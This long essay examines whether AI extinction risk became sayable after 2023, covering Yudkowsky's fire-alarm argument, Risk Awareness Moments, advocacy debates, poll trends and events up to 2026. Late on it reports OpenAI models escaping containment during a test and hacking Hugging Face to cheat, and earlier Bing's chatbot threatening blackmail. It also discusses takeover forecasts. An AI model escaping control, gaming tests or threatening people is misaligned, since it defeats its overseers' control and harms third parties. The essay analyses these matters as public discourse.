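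How much the cases count against her depends on what went wrong in each. Engineers warned against launching the Challenger space shuttle the night before it exploded, and managers overruled them. Nearly all governments accept that the climate is warming but disagree about who should pay to stop it. A fire alarm might not have helped in either case. Covid-19 is harder for her to explain away, since she wrote that she felt embarrassed to wear a heavy respirator among people without one.

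Grace wrote that gradual escalation did not look "obviously up to the challenge", so a list of its failures does not refute her. But the objector is right that if AGI could kill everyone, people have to coordinate before the disaster. Grace conceded much of this in a footnote. She was more worried about AI than most people were, and she suspected that people would act together on it too late. She could therefore be right about how people respond to danger while Yudkowsky is right that, with AI, the response will not be enough.

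### Escalation or alarm in 2023?

The order of events in 2023 fits gradual escalation fairly well. The pause letter, Hinton's resignation and the extinction statement came about a month apart, and each probably made the next less embarrassing. Six months from the release of ChatGPT to the statement is quick for an escalation, but an alarm in Yudkowsky's sense would have let everyone react without embarrassment at about the same time.

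It also matters what people were responding to. *AI fire alarm scenarios* begins with a mundane possibility in which new leading researchers emerge every couple of years and the world gradually notices how concerned they say they are. In the comments, after the extinction statement had appeared, someone asked whether Hinton and Bengio fit this scenario, and thought the world was very close to some fire alarms. The discussion also includes a remark that the connection between warning signs and responses "feels pretty random", except perhaps for the pause letter, the statement and Hinton's resignation. In all three, as in the Hawking example, respected people spoke up, though they would probably have had much less effect without ChatGPT and GPT-4.

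The sequence alone does not show whether there was an alarm or an escalation, since news of an alarm might take a few weeks to reach everyone. A better test is whether people's opinion of the danger changed. After an alarm, people who were already worried feel free to show it, and their opinion need not change. During an escalation, people become more worried as they see more evidence and hear others speak. Hinton's case fits an escalation, because he said he had changed his mind about how soon machines would overtake people. The researchers who, according to Yudkowsky, spoke more boldly in private than in public needed an alarm to speak openly.

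A survey could help separate the two by asking people how worried they were, and how worried they thought others were, before and after an event like the extinction statement. If only the second answer jumped, that would suggest an alarm. YouGov asked only the first question, and found slightly less concern about extinction in November 2023 than in April, before the statement. So the statement does not seem to have made the public lastingly more worried. These figures are consistent with the statement having made worried people more willing to speak, but also with it having reached too few people to matter.

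On balance, Grace's account describes 2023 better, at least for the public and governments. The extinction statement came closer to a real alarm for AI scientists, though only about danger, because they could all learn on the same day that some of the most respected people in their field shared the worry.

### Risk Awareness Moments

If concern grows gradually, it is hard to say when there is enough of it to make a difference. In the spring of 2023, Oliver Guest of Rethink Priorities proposed calling that point a Risk Awareness Moment. *Risk Awareness Moments (Rams)* (Guest, 2023) defines it as the point when the people who matter for a decision are so concerned about extreme risks from AI that extreme measures "become possible, though not inevitable".

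A measure counts as extreme if it is far outside the Overton window or very burdensome. The halt that the pause letter's signatories wanted was far outside the Overton window. Monitoring exactly what people do with the largest computing clusters would be very burdensome, because it would cost a great deal of money and create a risk of espionage. Who needs to be concerned depends on the measure. Laboratories might reach a safety agreement even if only their leaders were worried, while national regulation would require concern in government and perhaps among the public.

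Guest saw two main advantages in the term over "fire alarm" and "warning shot". It allows for any cause, such as an autonomous weapon killing civilians, politicians describing the danger compellingly, or a film frightening people, as *The Day After*, about nuclear war, frightened Americans in 1983. It also allows for any path, whether opinion changes overnight, in several lurches or smoothly. So both an alarm like Yudkowsky's and an escalation like Grace's could lead to a Risk Awareness Moment.

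Guest saw it as a lesser advantage that the term "Risk Awareness Moment" specifies a political situation. People sometimes call an event that changed few minds a "failed warning shot", but an event that made no new action possible would not count as a Risk Awareness Moment. This may be the term's most useful feature for judging 2023, because it directs attention to what people could have done afterwards.

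Guest said only that various audiences seemed to have "moved closer" to such a moment in about six months, not that 2023 had brought one for the world as a whole. ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Bing's chatbot seemed to have changed public discussion in the United States. American officials had restricted exports of chip technology to China because of what its military might do with advanced chips, which suggested they would take extreme measures against at least some dangers.

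Guest wrote that the pause letter "may be a sign" that academic computer scientists had reached their moment, but was unsure. The letter had 1,404 signatories at the time, many from other fields, while 30,000 people had attended a single machine learning conference in 2021. Guest also did not know what the academics who signed had thought a year earlier. The interviews in which early signatories admitted they did not share the letter's fears are another reason for doubt. Guest wrote before the extinction statement, which is better evidence of what computer scientists believed.

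Guest gave reasons why even people who fully understood the danger might fail to act. They might not be able to put adequate measures in place in time. They might decide the benefits were worth the risk, as someone hoping for a much longer life could. Or countries might fail to reach an agreement because each feared the other would break it.

Someone who accepts this distinction can agree with Barnett that society had started to take dangerous AI seriously in 2023, and perhaps that strict measures had become possible, which would count against the permission claim. They can also agree with Yudkowsky's defenders that nobody took the measures that mattered most, which would give some support to the response claim.

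But this works only if extreme measures became possible, which is hard to establish when nobody takes them. Extreme measures probably did not become possible in legislatures, judging by the members of Congress who praised Yudkowsky and Soares's book only in private. AI scientists could call for drastic limits with much less risk to their reputations after May 2023. So 2023 may have brought a Risk Awareness Moment for many AI scientists, but probably not for legislators.

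A later moment might leave little time to act. Guest pointed out that an AI powerful or harmful enough to frighten governments might be only slightly weaker than one that could cause an existential catastrophe, and that if AI improved suddenly enough, such a moment might never come. People could try to bring it forward by raising the alarm themselves, but the publicity might speed up AI development or attract reckless developers.

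In *Against Wake-Up Calls*, Leicht objected to relying on any single event. People in AI policy often make politically impossible proposals and, when challenged, say a wake-up call is coming. But a shock can lead to the wrong response. France fortified its border after the First World War, and in 1940 German forces went around the fortifications through the Ardennes.

*The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, a post on the EA Forum, argued that campaigners should win support through petitions, volunteers, hard conversations and a willingness to look weird to family and friends. A reader who agreed with much of this suggested that campaigners could still hope and prepare for "windows of opportunity", which need not be disasters. Grace had given advice similar to the post's in 2021. She wanted people to practise voicing slightly embarrassing worries, because doing so makes it easier for others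 to follow and for the same person to do it again.

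## What did AI risk writers think had changed by the end of 2023?

By the end of 2023, people who worried about AI generally agreed that it had become easier to say so in public. They disagreed about why it had been hard before. MIRI credited much of the change to public statements by respected scientists. Some writers thought they and their colleagues had misjudged what they were allowed to say, while others thought nobody would have listened before ChatGPT.

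The disagreement matters for the 2017 essay because Yudkowsky thought people held back for fear of looking foolish. If they instead held back because they did not believe in AGI or had never heard of the danger, an alarm that removed the embarrassment would have done little to make them act.

### An hour's search for headlines

The LessWrong user Akash sometimes talked to people who were nervous about saying in public that AI might overpower humanity. In March 2023, Akash spent about an hour looking for evidence that this would sound less strange than they feared, and posted the results as *The Overton Window widens*.

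In the *New York Times*, Ezra Klein had discussed a 2022 survey in which the median AI expert gave a 10% chance that people would lose control of advanced AI, resulting in extinction or something similarly permanent. Klein asked whether readers would work on a technology with those odds. *TIME* had covered the messages in which Bing's chatbot threatened to blackmail and hack Seth Lazar, the philosopher who would argue two months later that extinction was not an urgent priority. Vox had published a case for slowing AI down. Akash also quoted the heads of AI companies calling for caution, and cited poll results showing that 55% of Americans thought AI could eventually pose an existential threat and 55% wanted a federal agency to regulate it much as the government regulates medicines.

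Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Bill Gates wrote that AIs might run out of control, but in the same passage he said the problem was no more urgent than it had been a few months earlier. A CNN article on the list was about racist and sexist AI. In the most striking quotation from a company head, Sam Altman calls superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He wrote that in 2015, two years before Yudkowsky's essay, so it is not evidence of a recent change.

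Akash admitted that speaking up could still damage someone's reputation. But nervous people could cite the list to support their concerns, just as Grace thought they could cite an alarm.

Readers added examples. One, who spent time with entrepreneurs and investors, was surprised that these usually optimistic people were taking the arguments seriously. They had started calling Yudkowsky "Eliezer" since the Bankless interview. Another reader shared a tweet by Senator Chris Murphy, who claimed that ChatGPT had taught itself advanced chemistry and added, "Something is coming. We aren't ready." Many people told Murphy that his claim was wrong or overblown. He stood by his warning, replying that shaming politicians over terminology was easy and fun, but that he was pretty sure he had the premise right.

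A reader who had co-written one of the articles on the list was pleased but thought things were moving far too slowly. They pointed out that Stephen Hawking, Bostrom and Musk had been speaking out for close to a decade without changing what most people believed.

### How could an obvious sentence become unsayable?

The extinction statement troubled Wei Dai, a cryptographer who had written about AI on LessWrong for many years. In a comment on the LessWrong announcement, Dai asked whether it was "nuts" that such an obvious statement had ever fallen outside the Overton window, and that people now had to celebrate its return.

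Dai worried that if a whole society could avoid saying that extinction is worth preventing, the people building a superintelligence might also be missing other truths they needed to build it safely. Dai suggested two such truths. The first was that ageing is bad and deserves a large effort to prevent it. If people expected medicine to stop ageing soon, fewer people would die waiting for AI, and those who wanted to rush because they feared their own deaths might relax. The second was that wrong answers to philosophical questions could lead to irreversible mistakes, such as locking in today's values for ever or creating minds that suffer inside a computer.

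An OpenAI employee replied that the philosophical problem was important and neglected, but that they were too busy to work on it. Another reader doubted that many people would vehemently disagree with Dai about it. These replies suggest that the subject was neglected rather than forbidden. People may be silent about a question because they are busy or have never thought about it, not because it embarrasses them, so silence alone does not show that a subject is outside the Overton window. Dai wondered whether some philosophers had worried about AI for years but avoided the subject because it was not respectable. Nobody in the exchange knew of any.

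### Advocates who asked for silence

In autumn 2023, Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, co-founders of the London AI company Conjecture, accused people in their own movement of hiding what they believed. The two had discussed a halt to AGI development with safety researchers, investors and politicians, and said that too many had described the same tactic. These people wanted a halt but thought it infeasible, so they argued for something milder and didn't mention the halt, because they feared they would lose influence if their views seemed extreme.

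In November, Oliver Habryka and OliviaJ discussed the accusation in *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*. Habryka runs LessWrong. OliviaJ had worked at Conjecture for about half a year before moving to Washington, and had become more sympathetic to people who work with the government. Both disliked the accusations of lying and cowardice but thought there was a real problem.

Habryka said that for about five years, people working on AI governance had usually been the loudest in telling others to talk less about existential risk. They had urged colleagues to stay out of the media and not to approach powerful people, because doing so would make everyone "look like clowns" and "poison the well". He also described a hearing at which a senator was not too embarrassed to bring up apocalyptic risks from AI and ask Jason Matheny, who ran the RAND research institute, how likely they were and how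 soon they might come. Matheny said he did not know, which Habryka took for evasion, though it may have been an honest answer.

OliviaJ had heard secondhand of one case in which a congressional office took someone less seriously for mentioning existential risk. Other staff members had said, without giving evidence, that the subject would be badly received. OliviaJ was often tempted to mention extinction briefly and then move on to terrorists and bioweapons, which were easier to explain and closer to the policies under discussion. But an adviser who talks about balancing innovation and safety does not sound like someone who thinks everybody might die, so officials may never learn how worried the adviser is.

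Habryka had two explanations for the change in 2023 and did not choose between them. The first was that people had been deferring to this cautious advice until the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of the effective altruism movement's largest donors, and the fraud made people fed up with following the movement's consensus. They started speaking publicly, and the pause letter, Yudkowsky's article and the extinction statement followed. In this case, Habryka thought, they could have spoken out at least a year earlier, and perhaps in 2015, when Gates, Musk and Hassabis were already discussing the danger. The second explanation was that ChatGPT and GPT-4 made the change possible, and anyone who had raised the subject before them would have been ridiculed.

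The timing does not help decide between the two explanations, because FTX collapsed in November 2022, the same month OpenAI released ChatGPT. The events of 2015 can also support either one. Famous people spoke about the danger without being widely ridiculed, which suggests that others could have too. But no government did much about it, which suggests that talk was not enough.

### Was regulation possible before ChatGPT?

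Richard Ngo, a researcher on OpenAI's governance team, appears to have written a comment under the dialogue arguing that the wave of interest in regulation could not have happened before ChatGPT. Ngo thought that people generally take the risk from AI about as seriously as they take AGI itself. Hinton and Bengio, for example, became more worried once they took AGI more seriously. The exceptions included Stuart Russell and some of the people who want AI to develop faster.

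This agrees with what Ngo (2023) had written that April in *From the comments, on AI safety*. He had wanted one of his papers to establish the idea of AGI seeking power against its makers' wishes as a credible scientific hypothesis, because he thought most people who found it credible would also want to prioritize investigating it. He admitted that alignment researchers had not tried hard enough to set out their case in formal papers.

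LeCun, who was sceptical about both progress towards AGI and its dangers, also fits Ngo's rule. The rule also helps to explain why earlier systems caused less of a stir. AlphaGo only played a board game, and in 2021 Grace could still call a language model a "finicky and expensive bad writing generator". If Ngo is right, ChatGPT changed people's beliefs about AGI more than their willingness to admit them.

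Ngo nevertheless criticized both sides of the argument about speaking out. He thought the most pessimistic people in AI safety had been far too gloomy about what governments would do, and said he and others had told them so beforehand. He also thought safety advocates in Washington had been too slow and cautious after ChatGPT. He wrote that at least one person with solid Washington credentials should be saying publicly that they were seriously worried about AI taking over. But he added that outsiders undervalue these advocates, because the advocates cannot talk about their part in successes such as Biden's executive order.

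One reader replied that it was too early to say how much pessimism had been right, since governments might well do something catastrophically counterproductive in the next few years. The reader had also come to think that the "basic idea" of an earlier post was false, because some developments had alarmed a good number of people and really changed the landscape. The reader did not name the post, but it was almost certainly Yudkowsky's fire alarm essay, as the reader then resolved to trust "Eliezer's rhetoric about how the world works" less when Yudkowsky had no clear model to support it. This would make the reply one of the very few explicit verdicts against the essay, alongside Barnett's and the one on the EA Forum. But an event that alarms a good number of people does not contradict the agreed-sign claim, which is about everyone.

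Others argued about OpenAI's part in the change. Ngo, who disclosed that he worked there, thought that he and many others had been too pessimistic about the company's strategy of releasing models gradually. Someone suggested that OpenAI should have held ChatGPT back until GPT-4 was ready, arguing that this would have slowed Google DeepMind by a few months without harming public awareness. Another reader objected that it would have delayed public awareness by a few months too, since ChatGPT was what had raised it.

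On Ngo's view, both of Habryka's explanations could be partly right. Before ChatGPT, speaking frankly might have achieved little because few officials took AGI seriously. Afterwards, officials were more willing to listen, but people who had learned to be discreet were slow to notice.

### What the advocates' caution means for the essay

Yudkowsky described a world in which people were embarrassed to worry about AI. Some of the clearest accounts of that embarrassment from 2023 are about people who already believed that AI might kill everyone, including some who were in Washington to warn officials about it. They hid their worry much as the students in the smoke experiment did, except that they were often only guessing how officials would react. OliviaJ, for example, was relying on one second-hand story. That same year, Schumer opened a Senate meeting by asking his guests for the probability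 of doom.

This supports Yudkowsky's account of how people behave, since even experts on the danger behaved like his students. It also suggests that the barrier was lower than he thought, at least after ChatGPT. If advocates overestimated how foolish they would look, they could discover this by speaking up, without waiting for an alarm. Soares gives them much the same advice in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025).

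It is unclear how far this generalises. People who attend a meeting on AI are probably more open to the subject than most officials, and an adviser who is no longer invited may never find out why. In *tlevin's Shortform*, the grant-maker tlevin thought that AI safety advocates relied too much on the idea that bold proposals can widen the Overton window. Bold proposals can also make their supporters and allies look unreasonable, whereas a small success is hard to reverse and leaves less to ask for next time. As far as tlevin could tell, the more effective people in Washington look for small successes, but tlevin knew of little systematic evidence for either view.

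### "Persuasion is literally the easiest step"

More than two years later, Alfour (2026) offered a different explanation in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*. He wrote that most lawmakers and members of the public had never heard of AGI or the risk of extinction. He argued that policy groups had wrongly treated persuasion as the main difficulty, so they worried about respectability and the Overton window. ControlAI, a British campaign group, had been following his plan to inform politicians directly about superintelligence. Before the campaign, many experts had warned him that politicians could not bear to hear about extinction or binding regulation.

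Alfour divided the work into getting people's attention, informing them, persuading them and getting them to act. ControlAI cold-emailed politicians and briefed those who replied. It more or less skipped persuasion, because people already care about staying alive. In little more than a year, it briefed over 150 British lawmakers, and 112 supported its campaign. The "spectre" of his title is what he saw as the AI safety community's habit of finding clever reasons to do anything other than tell people plainly about the danger. He thought this habit had lasted a decade and had made the community ten years late in informing the public and its leaders.

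If most lawmakers had still not heard of extinction risk by 2025, the events of 2023 did not make even the danger common knowledge, at least among politicians. Alfour still relied heavily on those events. He showed lawmakers the extinction statement more often than any other evidence, though he complained that it was getting old and that the people involved had since become less explicit.

A critic replying to *The Spectre haunting the AI Safety Community* objected that, by their count, only 35 of the 112 names belonged to members of the House of Commons, which has 650. The others belonged to members of the House of Lords or of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The critic searched for public remarks on AI by five of the 35. One had given a speech about superintelligence, and the other four had said nothing or had talked about topics such as deepfakes and the effect of data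 centres on the climate. The same month, 33 members had backed a motion about the harm that chatbots might do to children. Alfour answered that the critic had overlooked the briefings and two House of Lords debates in January 2026, one about a possible international moratorium. The critic replied that the Lords debate five to ten subjects every working day.

The wording of the campaign statement is another reason for doubt. It notes that Nobel laureates, scientists and company heads have described extinction from AI as a global priority, and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. A politician can support both points without personally believing that AI might kill everyone, just as some people signed the pause letter without sharing the fears it expressed. But the statement also warns that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, and the politicians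 signed it publicly, which many of Alfour's advisers had apparently thought impossible.

A more substantial result was an amendment that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI models in a catastrophic emergency. Members of several parties proposed it in the Commons in March 2026, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, which compares the group with eight other British campaigns. The amendment is much closer than any signature to the "off switch" that MIRI wanted, although proposing a power is a long way from passing it into law.

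### What each explanation predicts

If Alfour is right, support should grow as more politicians receive briefings, and whether their colleagues already agree should matter little. If Ngo is right, support should rise when a new model makes AGI easier to believe in and fall if progress stalls, and the same briefings would have failed in 2021. If the advocates' caution was the obstacle, frank advisers should win more support than discreet ones with similar audiences. If Yudkowsky is right, well-informed politicians who believe the warning would still hesitate until they see that others accept it.

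Alfour's campaign does not test Ngo's prediction, because it all took place after ChatGPT. It is also a weak test of Yudkowsky's. Most of the politicians briefed seem to have been willing to support the statement, but these were politicians who had answered an email about superintelligence, and the statement committed them to very little. The members of Congress who praised Yudkowsky and Soares's book only in private faced a much harder request. ControlAI could separate the explanations better by briefing a randomly chosen group of politicians, telling half of them how many of their colleagues had already signed, and seeing whether that half signed more often. A large difference would favour Yudkowsky's explanation, and a small one Alfour's.

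One of Alfour's readers described a hesitation that more information does not resolve. Part of this reader's mind found the arguments for doom quite solid, while another part noticed how many people thought them absurd and wondered whether those people might be right. Yudkowsky's test of imagining that everyone else agrees is meant for people in this position. But the reader also disliked the government control over computers and private life that stopping AGI would seem to require, and common knowledge of the danger would not remove that objection.

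Another reader distinguished fake political actions, such as signing a vague statement, from real ones, such as passing a law that prevents companies from making a lot of money. Information might be enough to get lawmakers to sign a statement, but they would have to be convinced before they passed such a law. Alfour conceded that there were statements but still no laws. He wanted to lead politicians through a series of public steps, each harder and more important than the last.

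### People who did not welcome the wider window

Some people in these discussions thought the change was bad. One of Akash's readers believed that people would almost certainly survive the arrival of AGI and that researchers were making real progress on alignment. This reader expected the public to become more pessimistic about AI than the facts justified, because bad news spreads more easily than good.

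Another reader had liked AI safety when its supporters promoted neglected research, such as work on how models function. Now it seemed to be about fear and opposition to progress, and the reader wrote that they had not appreciated "the sheer darkness of the worldview". They worried that if the movement succeeded, governments would ban freely available models and OpenAI's competitors, and they thought nuclear power had met a vaguely similar fate. Someone replied that alignment research was continuing at full speed, but that this was not fast enough. They said everyone would still die if a company built AGI in 2037 and researchers were on course to solve alignment in 2042.

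More people welcomed the attention but feared that politics would spoil it. In the spring of 2023, a contributor to *Widening Overton Window* recalled the early months of Covid-19, when public discussion had seemed hopeful and people changed their minds when they heard good arguments, before everything became "politicized and stupid". The contributor valued the "opening for real conversation" about AI more than the shift in the Overton window, but thought the opening might not last. Others in the thread foresaw a tribal fight between people who wanted to slow AI down and people who wanted to speed it up. One feared that this would make AI companies less willing to listen to safety researchers, and another expected legislators to pass something useless and forget about it once GPT-4 no longer shocked anyone.

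A later article in the AI publication Transformer, *The AI safety movement needs normies*, suggested that a violent attack by someone influenced by writing about AI doom may have been a foreseeable result of raising the alarm before building a broad political movement. Such a movement could have given frightened and angry people something else to do. Safety groups condemned the attack, while some members of the public who disliked AI celebrated it.

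## Did the concern of 2023 last?

Concern about AGI is little help if it fades long before AGI arrives. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky attributed people's reluctance to act to their fear of looking foolish. His forecast therefore depends on whether they are free of that fear when AGI is close, and 2023 may have been too early to tell. If people had come to remember that year's warnings as a fad, repeating them later would have been more embarrassing than speaking up in 2022.

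If the worry of 2023 had vanished within a year or two, it would be hard to argue that a fire alarm had rung. But lasting worry does not prove that one rang, since it may have other causes.

### Forecasts that concern would fade

Some people predicted this in 2023. When the EA Forum commenter declared that Yudkowsky was wrong, someone replied that the concern might last for about a year, and that dangerously powerful AI might arrive two to four years later. That person added that people would by then dismiss the danger as a stale problem from 2023 until it was too late. The next person to reply was more hopeful and predicted that concern would grow as companies released more powerful systems. Another wrote that public concern about Covid-19 had dropped much more steeply than the danger had, and concluded that concern about AI would not rise steadily over the years, though it might spike at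 times.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies existential risk at the University of Cambridge, posted a longer warning on the same forum. He thought AI capable of threatening humanity was most likely more than ten years away. If so, scientists and politicians had staked their reputations on a catastrophe that was still distant. He warned that by 2028 the real danger might be just beginning, but the furore might look silly, as *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 book about the coming exhaustion of the planet, does to many people now.

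He advised campaigners to say plainly that nobody knew the date, and not to be triumphant about a debate they might lose again within five years. He also wanted them to stay on good terms with critics who study AI's present harms, because those critics were quite likely to look right in the meantime.

One reader answered that even if the most powerful AI was 20 or 30 years off, AI would still be doing impressive new things in 2033, so few people would think the advocates of 2023 had cried wolf. Ó hÉigeartaigh called this a strong counter-argument. Another reader disagreed, arguing that people would enjoy the benefits of AI, that training would keep language models from going rogue, and that the politicians and pundits who lead public opinion had "the collective attention span of a fish".

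### What Americans told YouGov

Few polls can show whether the concern lasted. Our World in Data, in *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?*, points out that most surveys about AI are snapshots and that comparable figures over many years are rare. The best series on extinction comes from YouGov, which has asked Americans the question behind the 46% figure several times since April 2023. MarketingProfs, in *How concerned are Americans about AI*, reported the result for late 2024, and YouGov (2025) published the result for June 2025.

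| Date of poll | Americans asked | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race |
|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 | 43% |
| 27 November to 3 December 2024 | 1,110 | 36% |
| 27 to 30 June 2025 | 1,112 | 43% |

The margin of error in the June 2025 poll was about four points, so a difference of three points between two of these polls could be chance. The fall of ten points by the end of 2024 is too large to be chance. Concern was still at 37% in March 2025, then rose six points in three months.

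The person who predicted the concern would last about a year was partly right. It fell, but even at its lowest more than a third of Americans still said they were concerned, and it later rose again.

Concern now differs more by political ideology than it did in 2023, as the title of a forum thread about the first survey suggested it might: *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it*. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that AI would end humanity. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reported that by September 2026 the figures were 61% and 44%.

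Someone in the same thread complained that the question was ambiguous, but that matters less when comparing years, because the ambiguity was there every time.

By one measure, the rise in general unease about AI in 2023 has lasted. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports the share of Americans who feel more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. That share rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023 and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. The latest figure comes from a survey of 3,488 adults in June 2026. Respondents may, however, have been thinking about jobs or privacy rather than extinction.

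Gallup (2026) found a dip more like YouGov's. The share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good was 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026.

### Why the panic settled

In *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier*, published in *The Atlantic* in August 2025, Matteo Wong suggested that predictions of doom had become less compelling once the shock of ChatGPT wore off. In 2024, chatbots were still telling people to use glue to stick cheese to their pizza. Technology executives also began to say that Chinese AI was a greater threat than rogue AI, which is an argument for developing AI faster.

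This fits Richard Ngo's view that people take the danger about as seriously as they take AGI itself. A chatbot that recommends glue makes AGI harder to believe in, so concern should fall, then recover when AI next does something impressive. Embarrassment isn't needed to explain the fall, since people answering an online survey reported less concern even though they had nobody to look foolish in front of.

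Wong thought in 2025 that the people warning of doom might be on the verge of a resurgence, partly because they were arguing more persuasively. In 2023 they had relied mainly on brief statements and open letters, which were easier to dismiss.

### Worried, but about other things first

Agreement that AI could kill everyone is a poor guide to how much people care about it. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. Jain (2026) calculated in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that 25% of voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI as a top issue, which leaves about 2% who did both.

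"Don't care" is too strong, because someone could care about AI and still rank it third, behind the cost of living and health care. Still, a legislator who saw these numbers would conclude that voters wouldn't object to a speech about extinction but would hardly notice if the legislator didn't give one. The poll also came before most of that summer's news.

### An evening at Harvard

Argument can move people without any news, at least briefly. On 11 March 2026, Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard on the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then spent about 35 minutes asking him about his arguments and raising objections, including that language models may be easier to align because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

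*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares anonymous answers that attendees gave before and after the event. Kestin and Soares matched both sets of answers for 89 of the roughly 180 attendees. In one question, attendees estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, if companies carried on largely unimpeded.

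The median answer rose from 50% to 70%, which makes the change look bigger than it was, because people chose from seven ranges and the median moved up by only one. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 did not change their answer, 29 moved up and six moved down. Among the 15 who had previously heard only a little about the subject, nine gave a higher probability and none gave a lower one. Two of the ten self-described experts gave a lower probability and none gave a higher one.

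The audience's agreement with the sentence in the extinction statement rose from 93% to 96%. In a national poll of 1,001 voters in July 2023, 70% had agreed with it, as had about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates surveyed in 2024. The audience's higher figures don't show that public concern had grown, because these people had chosen to attend an evening event about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Kestin and Soares acknowledged this, and also that people who had just heard the talk might have felt pressure to give higher answers.

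Respondents answered the second set of questions the same evening, so the survey cannot show whether the effect lasted a week. It gives some support to Gabriel Alfour's view that people mostly need informing, since the newcomers' views changed most.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The events of the summer reached far more people. In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing a cybersecurity test escaped containment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They did it to cheat on the test, according to the OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026). Hugging Face's engineers later recovered records of about 17,600 of the models' actions, spread over four and a half days.

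This weakens one argument from 2023, because the reader who expected the public to lose interest had assumed that training would keep language models from going rogue. Ó hÉigeartaigh's scenario, in which the furore looks silly by 2028, also depended on AI causing only fairly familiar harms until then.

In an EA Forum discussion of what to do next, a participant thought the incident had moved the Overton window. It was the first AI development that the participant's mother had heard of, and a friend with no connection to effective altruism had texted about it. This is only one person's account, but it suggests that many people had not heard of the extinction statement.

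Another participant had been reading Reddit, where the prevailing view was that anyone who believed in the incident was a shill who had fallen for AI marketing. This puzzled the participant, who thought anybody could understand that the models were very powerful and their makers could not control them. Ted Lieu, the Democrat who signed the extinction statement in 2023, and the Republican Nathaniel Moran had responded to the incident with an AI Kill Switch Act.

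Professional commentators saw the same disbelief. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* described the attack as the first publicly known case of its kind and said few people seemed ready to acknowledge its implications. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things*, urged readers not to "squander this fire alarm" and complained that many still thought it was a marketing stunt. Sam Altman said the attack was the first security incident he had felt so viscerally, and was surprised that others did not feel the same way.

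By AISafety.info's definitions, the break-in was a warning shot. It was not a fire alarm in Yudkowsky's sense, because people disagreed about whether it was what it appeared to be. Mowshowitz also passed on an observation that people who had read Yudkowsky grasped the gravity of the incident much better than those who had not. If that is true, the incident mostly alarmed people who were already prepared to take it seriously.

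### A resignation on drier ground

In September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that his employer and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Within days, the post had more than 100 million views. Lichtenberg compared it with Jan Leike's very similar post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024, which drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026, which drew roughly one million. The much lower counts for the two earlier posts suggest that 2023 did not leave the public permanently alert to such warnings, although views depend on much besides public concern.

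In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) explains why this warning spread when earlier ones did not. He compares the earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground, which smoulder among people who already care and then go out. By September, in his account, the Hugging Face break-in and breakthroughs such as OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, had made more people receptive to a warning.

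Lichtenberg put more weight on electricity and land. Polls showed opinion turning against data centres in February and March 2026, and by September 77% of people in one survey were worried about higher electricity rates. There was no such backlash in 2023, when Hinton left Google and gave his warning. On this account, many people who shared Coxon's post in 2026 were already angry about AI, and the risk of extinction gave them another reason to be.

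Lichtenberg also raised what the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim, true or false, seems more plausible simply because people keep hearing it. A cascade can make agreement look much wider than it is.

The polls taken that month probably caught concern at a peak, because they came within three weeks of the most widely read warning about AI so far. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that about two-thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported on 30 September that 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival, though Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others. Neither figure is comparable with YouGov's 46%, because the pollsters asked different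 questions.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

### Three nights in Toronto

The warnings continued in November, when Paul Christiano, the researcher whose 2019 article brought the term "warning shot" into AI safety, gave the Hinton Lectures over three nights in Toronto. He had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. He opened with what he called "the most important sentence", which was that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years (quoted in Wells 2026, *Driverless*). By a takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge, and that a president who wanted to stop them would be as helpless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die.

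Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that Christiano put the risk of an AI takeover in the following year alone at about 10%. He also said that AI laboratories should immediately stop some of their work on algorithms. Field (2026) reported in *'Sock puppets'* that Hinton, who shared the stage with Christiano, thought that superintelligence was closer than people had expected and that nobody knew how to control it.

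This goes further than the extinction statement, which gave no date, because Christiano named one that was close. But Wells, a Canadian political journalist, began his account by saying it was hard to believe he was writing it. He had been reading about the risks of AI "distractedly", like everyone else, until two leading experts made them feel urgent. So although he follows the news for a living, he had known about the danger for some time without quite taking it in.

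### Does speaking up still cost anything?

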